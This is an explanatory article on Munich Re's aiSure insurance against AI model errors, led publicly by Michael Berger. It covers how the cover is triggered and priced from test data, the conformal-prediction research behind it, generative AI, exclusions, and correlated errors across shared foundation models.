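# Michael Berger on insuring AI model errors at Munich Re

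## Michael Berger and the AI insurance that Munich Re sells

Michael Berger is an insurance specialist who led Insure AI, the team at the German company Munich Re that insures businesses against losses from wrong AI outputs. Munich Re is a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, but it also sells some cover directly to businesses. It insured its first AI model in 2018 and now sells this cover under the name aiSure. For example, a bank that screens payments with a fraud-detection model loses money when the model lets a fraudulent payment through. aiSure can reimburse the bank for that loss even if nobody built or ran the model carelessly.

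Berger bases his case for the business on the claim that even the best AI model will sometimes be wrong, because its outputs are probabilistic. He made this argument in *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), an interview with the trade magazine Risk & Insurance. Munich Re insures the residual error, which is the chance of error that remains after good building and testing. According to Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, Berger later told a Canadian audience that an insurer can price this risk without waiting for claims, since sound test data already show how a model's errors are distributed.

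### Berger's career and role

Berger came to AI from finance and corporate insurance. According to Mplify's short profile *Michael Berger*, he holds a doctorate in finance and a master's in business administration from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in philosophy from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, and a master's in information and data science from the University of California, Berkeley. He first worked for Munich Re in Munich and London, where he structured insurance and reinsurance for corporate clients, designing contracts for risks that standard policies fit badly. He moved to Palo Alto, California, in 2016, two years before the first AI policy.

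Berger says he made the switch because he had long been interested in how people should make decisions under uncertainty. He told Dewey on the Siemens podcast *Insuring AI on the factory floor* that he took up data science to find out where machine learning reaches its limits, and that this led to the idea of insuring some of those limits.

Berger was still the public head of the business in autumn 2025. NICC's recap of the National Insurance Conference of Canada includes a programme that lists him as "Head of AI Insurance, Munich Re", and WebMobi's *National Insurance Conference of Canada 2025* dates the event to September. By 27 February 2026 a colleague, Michael von Gablenz, was speaking as Head of Insure AI. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* also give him that title and place him in Palo Alto. Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* says he has worked on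 AI risk since 2018. Munich Re does not appear to have explained publicly when or why he took over the title, and Berger's current role is unclear. Most of Berger's statements on AI insurance date from 2022 to 2025, when he spoke as head of the team.

### From the first policy to a dedicated team

Munich Re's first AI policy, in 2018, covered an anti-fraud model. According to its *Insuring Generative AI*, the company insured its first large language model a year later, about three years before ChatGPT made such models familiar. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, wrote that aiSure "found few takers" after its launch at the end of 2018. Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021, after more companies had begun using machine learning.

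In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* (March 2026), Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at the specialist insurer Mosaic, said that Munich Re had sold this type of contract since 2018 but did not brand it as AI at the time. That is hard to reconcile with Banham's account, in which the product was called aiSure from the start. Bertram and Banham agree, though, that the early contracts insured a vendor's promise about how well its software would work.

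By 2024 half of Berger's team was in the United States and half in Munich. He saw most demand in the US, in Europe (including the London insurance market) and in Israel, where companies were building models for fraud detection and cybersecurity. Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team, said in the podcast *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025) that Munich Re still examined every case individually, with its own data scientists questioning the client's. IT security had produced the most cases, followed by renewable energy.

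### What a customer can buy

The buyer of AI insurance pays a premium, which depends on how likely the model is to fall short and how much that would cost. The trigger is the event or measurement that obliges the insurer to pay, and the limit is the most it will pay. An insurer can pass on part of the risk, along with part of the premium, by buying reinsurance. Berger said in 2024 that his team worked mainly through the Munich Re group's own primary insurers, the companies that deal with the buyer directly, but that it was open to reinsuring others.

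AI vendors bring in more of the business than companies that use AI do, according to Bärnreuther. Many vendors are start-ups that may have a good product but little reputation with large customers. Such a vendor can offer a performance guarantee, a promise to compensate the customer if the model's accuracy falls below a stated level. The guarantee becomes a liability on the vendor's balance sheet, and aiSure takes over that liability. Munich Re's *aiSure* page calls this form of cover "contractual liabilities".

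The guarantees vary. Augury, which diagnoses the health of industrial machines from vibration and temperature data, offers a warranty under which Munich Re pays for repair and replacement if the model misses a failure. Twaice estimates the condition of electric-car batteries from data alone. If an estimate is off by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times the fee for that battery. A solar monitoring company promised to detect every fault with no false alarms. Bärnreuther was not worried by that promise, because the company had plenty of data and a stricter promise only changes the price.

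He said that in the solar case, the customer reports an error to the vendor with proof, the vendor pays the customer, and the vendor then claims the amount from Munich Re. The customer's contract is with the vendor throughout.

In a 2022 conversation summarised in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, Berger said that Munich Re and the vendor together identify the uses in which the model performs reliably, and that Munich Re cannot guarantee its performance outside them. One client's model sorted harmful posts so that a social media platform's moderators could see the worst first. If it underperformed, the platform would need more moderators or longer shifts, and the guarantee would pay for this ordinary operating cost even though there had been no accident or lawsuit.

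The second form of aiSure, "own damages", protects a company against its own losses from using AI, whether it built, bought or adapted the model. Munich Re gives the example of a car manufacturer that relies on AI for final quality control and would lose money if the model's error rate rose above the agreed threshold and substandard cars reached the sales locations.

Munich Re used to sell this second form under a separate name, aiSelf. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes aiSelf as extending what aiSure did for vendors to companies running self-developed or purchased models. (Unlike Munich Re, Emerj's summary describes aiSelf as a product for vendors.) Munich Re's example is a regional bank that wants to replace human property valuers with a model before granting mortgages. The bank's professional indemnity insurance had protected it against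 overvaluation by people, and it worries about overvaluation by the model. Munich Re would pay when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This test is looser than a numerical threshold because somebody has to decide what a human valuer would have done.

The third form covers liability to other people, mainly for discrimination. An employer that screens job applications with AI, or a hospital that uses it to prioritise patients, may face a lawsuit alleging that the model disadvantaged a protected group, and the policy would cover the resulting damages and financial losses. Munich Re's current page lists copyright infringement, hallucinations (false statements from a generative model asked for factually correct ones) and regulatory fines under the same heading. This form seems to be newer than the others, since in March 2024 Berger said Munich Re was still structuring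 covers for discrimination and copyright with existing clients. He planned to express discrimination as an error rate on a fairness measure so that the team could reuse its existing pricing methods.

### When the policy pays

Liability insurance normally pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for somebody else's loss, and professional policies often depend on whether a person was careless. Berger left that test out of the performance covers because a model can cause a loss even when nobody was careless. He described two claims to Risk & Insurance. In one, a fraud-detection model by chance received a larger share of difficult cases than its training data had contained, and its performance dropped. Nothing systematic had changed, and the data scientists had done nothing wrong. In the other, the relationship between the model's inputs and the correct outputs changed. The client's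 monitoring and retraining did not keep up, and for a couple of months its automated decisions were wrong more often than expected.

Berger added that his team had not really seen a loss that came from a mistake by the data scientists. I read the second claim as a borderline case, because the team that took months to restore its model may have been careless or just unlucky.

Under a policy that required negligence, payment would depend on the answer to that question. Berger's cover pays "regardless of what the underlying reason is", so the parties only have to agree on how the model performed. The discrimination cover is different because it insures against lawsuits.

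Berger named two triggers for the performance covers. Under the first, the insurer pays for every individual error, such as a missed fraud or an undetected machine failure. Under the second, it pays only when an error statistic crosses an agreed threshold, and the customer bears the losses from errors within that threshold.

An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. A vendor guarantees that its model will catch 99% of fraud by value. Over the policy year a client faces $100 million of attempted fraud, and the model catches 98.2% of it. The client loses $1.8 million. The guarantee allowed for $1 million of missed fraud, so the shortfall is

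(99% − 98.2%) × $100 million = $0.8 million.

The vendor owes the client $0.8 million and recovers that sum from the insurer, while the client bears the other $1 million. If the vendor had promised to compensate the client for every missed fraud, the insurer would owe the full $1.8 million. The table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse year, with a policy limit of $3 million.

| Fraud caught, by value | Fraud missed | Payment if each error counts | Payment if only the shortfall below 99% counts |
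| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.4% | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | nothing |
| 98.2% | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 95.0% | $5.0 million | $3.0 million (limit) | $3.0 million (limit) |

If every error is insured, a model that performs exactly as promised still costs the insurer $1 million a year, and the premium has to cover that before it covers any losses from bad luck. A threshold excludes this predictable loss. The choice of measure also matters, because a model could catch 99.5% of fraudulent payments by number and still break the guarantee if the few it missed were large.

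Both triggers depend on the vendor's log of the model's predictions, which the vendor later compares with what actually happened (the ground truth). Berger told Emerj that tying the payment to the size of the shortfall also helps guard against customers exaggerating a failure.

### Mosaic, and what is known of sales, limits and claims

The clearest public figure for the size of the cover comes from a partnership with Mosaic. Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* on 27 February 2026 that the two companies offer AI vendors initial cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and sells the policies through its cyber specialists, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analytics. Von Gablenz said the arrangement brings aiSure's underwriting experience "to the reinsurance side", the role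 Berger had called a possibility two years before.

Mosaic sets the threshold individually for each policy. Bertram's examples were promises that a valuation model would come within 10% of the final sale price, that a quality-control system would find 95% of defects, and that a fraud tool would identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, Mosaic wants historical data that compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, to check that each promise is realistic. The policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to the customer's existing cyber and technology insurance.

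The Mosaic maximum of 15 million is useful to a start-up with a guarantee to honour, but would do much less for a large company whose model goes badly wrong. Bärnreuther's example of a big AI loss was a house-valuation model that failed to adjust when prices fell and cost its owner more than $300 million, twenty times that maximum.

Few other figures are available. Munich Re's aiSure page and FAQ don't give premium income, the number of policies, a standard coverage limit or total claims paid. They name clients including the cybersecurity companies Deep Instinct and BforeAI, the earthquake-warning company SeismicAI, and Barker, which values luxury assets used as collateral and pays the difference when a valuation proves wrong. The client list shows that the product sells, but not whether premiums have covered losses.

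The public evidence on claims is anecdotal. Berger described two cases, and Bärnreuther described another, in which a fraud model had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. When the pandemic came, honest customers began booking that way too, the model's errors rose, and the vendor could not retrain it fast enough. Munich Re had "several small losses". Its policies run for one year, so it can reprice or withdraw each year. It also caps the total it will insure across all fraud models, but Bärnreuther did not give the figure.

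The public descriptions also don't establish what a given policy would pay. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that Munich Re's public materials centred on model performance and drift, the decline in accuracy as real-world data diverge from the training data. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, but they warn that the contract itself may be narrower.

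## How the team estimates and prices a model's errors

Insurers usually price a risk from past claims. A motor insurer knows how often young drivers crash because it has paid for thousands of their crashes. AI insurers have no comparable record, so Berger would use test results. Developers already test their models on data they kept out of training, and Urosevic quotes Berger as saying insurers can use statistically robust tests "to infer error distributions for specific models".

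A model will always make some errors, so the insurer mainly has to price the chance that it makes more than expected. In Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Berger compared this with reinsurance. A primary insurer expects to pay out a certain share of its premiums in claims, and its reinsurer takes on the risk that the share turns out higher. Jascha Prosiegel, who led Munich Re's AI underwriting in North America, drew the same comparison in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for a seminar of actuaries. Prosiegel described the cover as insurance against errors "above expectation".

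### From technical review to premium

The team first reviews how the client built the model. Berger told Emerj that the team looks at how the client collects and labels data, whether the labelling stays consistent over the model's life, and how the client trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. If the model detects malware, Munich Re's cybersecurity experts join the review. The team then examines performance data, which Prosiegel says includes stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Subsets matter because a good average can hide a group of cases that the model handles badly.

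The team next estimates how likely each value of the client's performance measure is, such as the share of fraud the model catches. It uses this distribution to help set the guarantee threshold and to estimate how often and how badly the model is likely to fall short, which determines the premium. Berger told Computer Weekly that the approach works for any black-box model, meaning one whose internal workings are hard to interpret. That is plausible, because the team mainly needs the model's outputs and the correct answers, though it depends on the client for both.

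Munich Re doesn't appear to have published its pricing formula, but Berger told Insurance Business that its limits range from €5 million to €50 million per model. The top of that range is more than three times the maximum Mosaic offers.

### The 2023 paper on failure rates

Berger co-wrote the most detailed public account of how to estimate a failure rate. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, a joint paper by Oxford and Munich Re researchers, studied models that predict a number, such as the health of a battery. Call the model's inputs X, its prediction μ(X) and the true value Y. The user can tolerate an error of up to τ in either direction, so the tolerated interval is

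I = [μ(X) − τ, μ(X) + τ].

The researchers wanted to estimate the chance that Y lies outside I without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

They used conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into an interval with a known chance of containing the true value. The user sets aside some cases with known answers, called the calibration set, and measures the model's error on each one. If 90% of those errors are smaller than 8, an interval extending 8 on either side of a new prediction should contain the true value about 90% of the time. This works only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it could just as well have been one of them.

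Normally the user picks the 90% and the method supplies the interval. Singh and colleagues turned this around, because a customer's tolerance already fixes the interval. They look for the widest conformal interval that fits inside I and take its failure rate. The truth must lie inside I at least as often as it lies inside the narrower interval. If α is the average of these failure rates over possible inputs and calibration sets, then

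P(Y in I) ≥ 1 − cα.

The split method uses separate data for training and calibration, and its bound holds with c = 1. A second method retrains the model many times, leaving out one case each time. It makes better use of scarce data, but the researchers could prove the bound only with c = 2. In their experiments, its estimates behaved as though c were about 1.

In the simplest case, the tolerance is the same for every prediction and the data haven't changed, and the calculation comes down to counting. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 held-out errors exceed the tolerance. The estimated failure rate is

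30 / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 3.0%,

so the model should stay within the tolerance about 97% of the time.

This estimate is less certain than it looks. The bound holds for the average of many such estimates, but an insurer usually has one calibration set from one client. Thirty failures in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 2% and 4.3%. The bound also applies to the failure rate averaged over all inputs. A valuation model that fails on 1% of ordinary houses and 20% of unusual ones would have a failure rate of about 3% if one house in ten were unusual, but the rate would be much higher for a lender that specialised in unusual houses.

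Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could work out the true failure rate. The true values averaged about 85, and the tolerance was 10. They ran 100 trials with different divisions of the data, using four types of model and datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases. On average, every version of the method slightly overstated the risk, which is safer for an insurer than understating it. Individual estimates from the split method varied much more than those from the other versions, especially with little data.

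An invented contract shows how this uncertainty affects the price. The vendor of the model with 30 failures guarantees a failure rate of no more than 4%. The customer makes 1,000 predictions a year, and the insurer pays $10,000 for every failure after the fortieth. The table shows the average yearly payment if failures are independent. A real premium would also include expenses and a margin.

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Average payment per year |
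| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 30 | about $900 |
| 4% | 40 | about $25,000 |
| 5% | 50 | about $102,000 |

If the true failure rate is 3%, the insurer pays only in the 3 or so years in 100 when bad luck pushes failures above 40, so that bad luck costs little to insure. The insurer's main risk is that it has the rate wrong, since the test data also allow a rate of 4%. A larger test set would narrow the range of possible rates, as long as the model keeps doing the same work.

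Many of Munich Re's clients sell models that sort cases into classes, such as fraudulent and honest payments, so the 2023 result doesn't apply to them directly. In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to classification and compared it with established techniques on five image datasets. No technique was best in every test. Their conformal method was cautious, sometimes excessively, while isotonic regression was more accurate but often understated the risk. The researchers had no proof that their method would always avoid understating it.

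Michael von Gablenz says in his interview with Munich Re that the team uses its research in pricing and underwriting. Neither he nor Berger has explained publicly which methods the team applies to which policies.

### When past tests mislead

The two claims that Berger described to Risk & Insurance in 2024 show where pricing from test data works and where it works less well. The first arose from a fraud model's run of difficult cases, which Berger attributed to chance. If he was right, the run is the kind of variation an error distribution describes, and the insurer can charge for it in advance. But chance can be hard to distinguish from a change in the fraud itself. An unusually high share of difficult cases among a few dozen frauds may be luck, but the same share among many thousands probably means that fraudsters have changed their behaviour.

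The second claim arose because the client's monitoring was slow to detect distribution shift, a change after testing in a model's input data or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, as when a fraud model's owner expands into a new country. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, short-term hotel bookings used to indicate fraud but became normal in the pandemic.

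The 2023 paper deals only with covariate shift. Singh and colleagues simulated increasingly strong shifts and found that the ordinary versions of their method began to understate the risk. Weighted versions, which give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, did not understate the risk on average, but their estimates varied widely when the shift was strong. The researchers also supplied the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate. Reweighting can't solve concept drift because the old answers are out of date. Singh and colleagues left such changes to future work and named finance as a field where customers' behaviour can shift abruptly.

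Berger's argument is therefore strongest for chance variation. Test data show how often a model was wrong under the test conditions, but not how likely those conditions are to change or how many months the client will take to notice. Past variation in performance gives some clue to how likely a change is, and the team's review of monitoring and retraining helps it judge how soon the client would notice. The lack of a long claims record still matters, because an insurer would learn a lot about both from claims.

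This problem arises in mortgage lending. According to a summary of a Financial Times report published alongside Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, US lenders are exploring insurance for errors by credit-screening models. The cover is for "excess" defaults linked to misclassification and excludes broad economic downturns. But a downturn is itself a case of concept drift, because borrowers who would have repaid in a good year now default. The lender and insurer would have to agree on which defaults the model should have predicted. Berger's performance cover avoids such disputes by paying whatever the cause, but the insurer then has to include the risk of a downturn in its price.

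### The remark about the law of large numbers

Urosevic also paraphrases a puzzling remark by Berger that standard actuarial assumptions such as the law of large numbers don't hold for AI output errors or for copyright infringement by generative models. The law states that the average of many independent results from the same process will settle close to the true average. Berger gave the failure of such assumptions as a reason for hiring mathematicians and statisticians straight from their doctorates.

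Taken literally, the remark conflicts with the team's own research. Singh and colleagues use the law of large numbers to show that their estimate stabilizes as they add test inputs, and anyone who estimates an error rate from 1,000 test cases relies on the same law.

The remark makes more sense if Berger meant the insurer's whole portfolio. Munich Re insures far fewer models than a motor insurer does cars, and the models differ greatly. Their errors may also coincide. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that this happens with models that share data, algorithms or an underlying model. Berger may also have been thinking of drift. If a model's true error rate changes after testing, more of the old test cases only make the estimate of the earlier rate more precise.

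### Hallucinations as errors

Berger applies the same approach to generative AI. He calls a hallucination "just an error", conceptually the same risk his team already insured in other models, but he told Computer Weekly that it takes more detailed analysis.

Errors are harder to define for a chatbot than for a fraud model. A fraud model answers one question, and the bank eventually learns whether the answer was right, whereas a chatbot can answer almost anything, and two good answers may have few words in common. In its 2024 paper on generative AI, Munich Re therefore requires the developer to tie the evaluation to a single task and restrict the inputs, for example by limiting the topics and format of questions. The parties must also define a false answer very clearly. The developer then tests the application on a representative sample of those inputs. Once each answer counts as either acceptable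 or false, the insurer can calculate an error rate and price it much as it would a fraud model's.

Without these limits, a single error rate could be very misleading. For example, a shop's chatbot might give false answers to 1% of questions about opening hours and 15% of questions about refunds. Its overall error rate would then depend on how many customers asked about each topic that month.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues, including von Gablenz but not Berger, measured how much a change of subject affects conformal prediction. This method produces a set of possible answers that should include the correct one 90% of the time. The researchers calibrated it for 16 open language models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. For every model, there were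 some pairs where the sets included the correct answer well under 90% of the time, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The results improved when the researchers gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones. This correction needs a batch of the new questions in advance, and they haven't extended it to free text, which is what most chatbots produce.

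### Discrimination and copyright

Berger also wants to measure discrimination as an error rate, using an agreed fairness metric. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, presents a method designed to predict the same range for a person as it would if their race or gender were different. In an experiment predicting law students' first-year grades, the standard method gave the same student different ranges depending on race, with an average difference of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The new method reduced this difference to zero, and its ranges still included the true grade about 90% of the time, though they were about 9% wider.

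The result depends on a causal model of how race affects the student's other data, and such models are open to dispute. The grade prediction itself stays as unfair as before, so an employer that ranked applicants by it would gain nothing from the fairer range.

Munich Re acknowledges that some fairness metrics are incompatible with one another and that they don't necessarily match legal definitions of discrimination. A model's user could therefore lose a lawsuit even if the model met the agreed threshold, so the error rate is only a rough guide to the loss on a policy that covers such lawsuits.

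Copyright raises a similar difficulty. In *Safer Prompts* (2025), Reißinger, Li and colleagues measured how alike two images were by using a model called CLIP to turn each into a list of numbers, then calculating the lists' cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. They treated a score above 0.85 as a high risk of infringement. When they gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 captions from 5,000 of its training images, 67 captions (1.3%) produced an image above that threshold. They then generated 75 new images from each of those 67 captions, and 41.4% of the new images were above it. Prompts with step-by-step instructions to be original cut the share to 9.6%.

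An insurer could thus arrive at 1.3% or 41.4% for the same generator, depending on which prompts it tested. A similarity score is also not a legal judgment. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) asked people to judge images of 50 comic characters because distance measures can miss obvious infringements and AI detectors raise false alarms. Munich Re's answer is for both parties to agree on a narrower definition of infringement than the law uses. This makes the risk measurable but leaves the customer exposed if a court takes a broader view.

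### When the underlying model changes

Sarna and colleagues also found that a safeguard that works on one model may barely work on its successor. Adding an instruction to be original reduced infringement by 85% on Stable Diffusion 2 but by only 8% on Stable Diffusion 3. Many companies build their products on a foundation model, a large general model that its owner can update at any time. After an update, the test results an insurer relied on when writing a policy may no longer apply.

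Munich Re asks developers of such applications for stricter monitoring and lists three possible changes to the policy. It can pause the cover when it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model, adjust the guaranteed threshold, or adjust the premium. These terms make the risk easier to insure, but they leave the customer with part of it. Munich Re could pause a company's cover because of the same sudden drop in performance that the company bought it to protect against. The policy's usefulness would then depend on how much notice the customer gets and whether losses before the pause are still covered, which Munich Re's paper does not specify.

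### Agents

An audience member at the Canadian conference asked Berger about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. According to Urosevic, he replied that "real-world impact" brings "real-world risk", and that companies have to let AI make decisions for them if they want the full benefits of automation. In the reported answer, he didn't explain how to test an agent.

Berger's method should carry over to an agent with a narrow job. If an agent issues refunds of up to $200 under written rules, a tester can run thousands of realistic requests and count the wrong refunds, and the cap limits the loss from each one. An agent with access to email, files and payments is much harder to test because each action changes the situation it faces next. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a 50-step task has about a 40%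 chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Some errors will be harmless or easy to reverse, so the insurer also needs to know which ones cost money.

The cost of an agent's errors depends heavily on where it is used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates an agent in financial services as riskier than the same system in retail inventory management, because errors in financial services can lead to regulatory action and market losses. To price the agent, an insurer would need to know its error rate, how much money it can move in each deployment, and whether anyone checks its actions before they take effect.

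## Unclear cover in ordinary policies and losses from shared models

A business that has never bought AI insurance may still be covered for some of its AI's mistakes. If its ordinary liability or property policy neither includes nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for a loss that AI caused. Insurers call this silent AI. The insurer carries a risk it never priced, and the customer can't be sure of being paid.

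### The precedent of silent cyber

The term copies "silent cyber". Lyons (2026) recounts in *Arising Out of AI?* that about twenty years ago, insurers realised that standard policies were paying for hacking and data breaches that nobody had considered when setting the premiums. They responded, slowly, with exclusions and separate cyber policies. According to Leung and colleagues, the Lloyd's insurance market began requiring property reinsurance contracts to expressly include or exclude cyber losses only after NotPetya, destructive malware that spread in 2017. The deadline for doing so was 2020.

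Berger told the Canadian conference that insurers now have to ask how much AI risk their existing products cover and how much they want to cover. Urosevic reports him saying that some insurers were filing AI exclusions for general liability policies and for the umbrella and excess policies that add higher limits. Others were selling affirmative cover, whose wording expressly includes AI losses. Berger expected it to become clearer over time which risks belong in existing policies, which insurers should exclude, and which need a policy of their own.

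Berger doesn't think every AI loss needs a new policy. He told Risk & Insurance in 2024 that if a cyberattack shuts down a model and the business loses income, that is a classic cyber insurance claim. He thought the real gap in cover was for model errors that happen without negligence.

Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. This is the only estimate of how much AI risk is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it gains if businesses think their existing cover is unreliable.

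### One wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could apply for a discount after buying the ticket. Although the chatbot's message linked to the correct policy, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to reimburse the passenger. Berger's team describes the case in Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI liability in the US that doesn't name Berger. The paper also explains what the main types of business insurance cover. It doesn't discuss how they would apply to Air Canada's loss, but its analysis makes that fairly easy to work out.

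General liability insurance mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, and the passenger suffered neither. Overpaying for a ticket is a pure financial loss, which these policies often exclude. They also cover some "advertising injury", such as defamation and copyright infringement, but a wrong answer about a discount is neither. Property insurance would require physical damage, and directors' and officers' insurance would require a claim against the airline's managers.

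Among ordinary policies, technology errors-and-omissions insurance (tech E&O) is the best candidate for covering AI errors. It can cover a customer's financial loss when a technology product or service fails, but Munich Re interprets "failure" as mistakes so severe or frequent that using the AI becomes pointless, such as when a self-driving car can't find its lane in the rain. Munich Re thinks a chatbot that hallucinates occasionally but is otherwise reliable would probably not qualify. Some cyber policies also require a failure.

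On this reading, the airline would have a better claim if its chatbot had misled every passenger who asked about discounts. A few hundred unrelated wrong answers over a year might cost as much, but none of them would show that the product had failed. Berger wants to insure this residual error, but even aiSure would pay only if the parties had agreed beforehand on what counts as a false answer and, under a threshold trigger, if false answers had exceeded the threshold.

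Munich Re sells the cover that would fill this gap, so its reading warrants some caution. It acknowledges that its view is one of several and that earlier analyses by brokers and another insurer reached contradictory conclusions. The answer in any real case would depend on the contract.

Physical losses raise the opposite problem, because too many policies may pay. In another of Munich Re's examples, an AI system controlling a chemical process exceeds the safety limits and starts a fire. The property policy would probably pay for the building, general liability for injured bystanders, and workers' compensation for injured employees. An insurer that had sold all three policies could owe money under each for a single model error.

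### Exclusions and the cover that replaces them

*Mind the Gap* also stated in 2024 that insurers had not yet started to exclude AI losses expressly. This has since changed, as Munich Re predicted. Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, and in January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

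The definition is broad. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits. An insurer might argue that a fraud model's score is also a "response", although few people would call such a model generative. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

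The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, and Berkley intends it for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. Verisk's forms would make little difference to the Air Canada loss, which general liability insurance was unlikely to cover anyway, but Berkley's exclusion could remove the errors-and-omissions claim that the airline might have argued.

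In March 2026, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that largely restores the cover that Verisk's broadest form removes. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from the business's use of AI. In one of HSB's examples, an appliance shop's employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the instructions cause a leak. HSB sells the cover only through partner insurers, which add it to their own policies. When HSB announced the cover, it still needed regulators' approval.

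HSB's announcement doesn't list pure financial loss, so the policy doesn't appear to fill the Air Canada gap. A policy from the start-up Testudo seems closer to filling it. Big "I" describes it as covering other people's financial losses from errors and misstatements in AI outputs, and mentions customer service chatbots as a typical use.

It isn't yet clear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Testudo's co-founder, whose company benefits from them, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, which looks too high. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that nobody yet knew what each would do (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). An article that September was still headlined *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes,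 2026). For now, two businesses with the same chatbot and the same kind of policy may have different cover because they chose different insurers.

### Why shared models worry insurers

Exclusions and affirmative policies determine which insurer pays for a loss, but they don't reduce the chance that many losses happen at once. Berger told the Canadian conference that foundation models introduce "a common element between different AI models and different companies". If one application misses an event, others built on the same model may miss it too. He compared the problem with natural catastrophes and cyber events. A storm, for example, can damage thousands of insured houses in one night.

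Insurers call this aggregation risk. An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows why it matters even when it leaves the average loss unchanged. An insurer sells 100 policies, and each has a 2% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. The expected total is

100 × 2% × $1 million = $2 million,

whether or not the losses are related. The difference lies in how far the total can stray from that average. If ρ is the correlation between any two policies' losses, the standard deviation of the total for n policies is

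$1 million × √(n × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between policies | Standard deviation, 100 policies (expected loss $2 million) | Standard deviation, 1,000 policies (expected loss $20 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | $1.4 million | $4.4 million |
| 0.1 | $4.6 million | $44 million |
| 0.3 | $7.8 million | $77 million |
| 1 (all fail together) | $14 million | $140 million |

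With 100 independent policies, the chance of losing $10 million or more in a year is about 1 in 29,000. If all the policies fail together, the insurer loses $100 million in one year out of 50 and nothing in the rest. Premiums that only matched the expected loss would take 50 years to cover that $100 million.

The last column of the table shows how correlation limits the safety that insurers normally gain by selling more policies. When losses are independent, selling more policies cuts the standard deviation from 70% of the expected loss to 22%. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation stays at more than twice the expected loss however many policies the insurer sells.

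### How similar different models' errors are

An insurer could try to spread the risk by choosing clients that use different foundation models. This works best if those models make different mistakes, but several studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, around twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models were more likely to share their errors, which is a problem for insurers because they would prefer to insure accurate models.

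The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Checking one model's answer against several others is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

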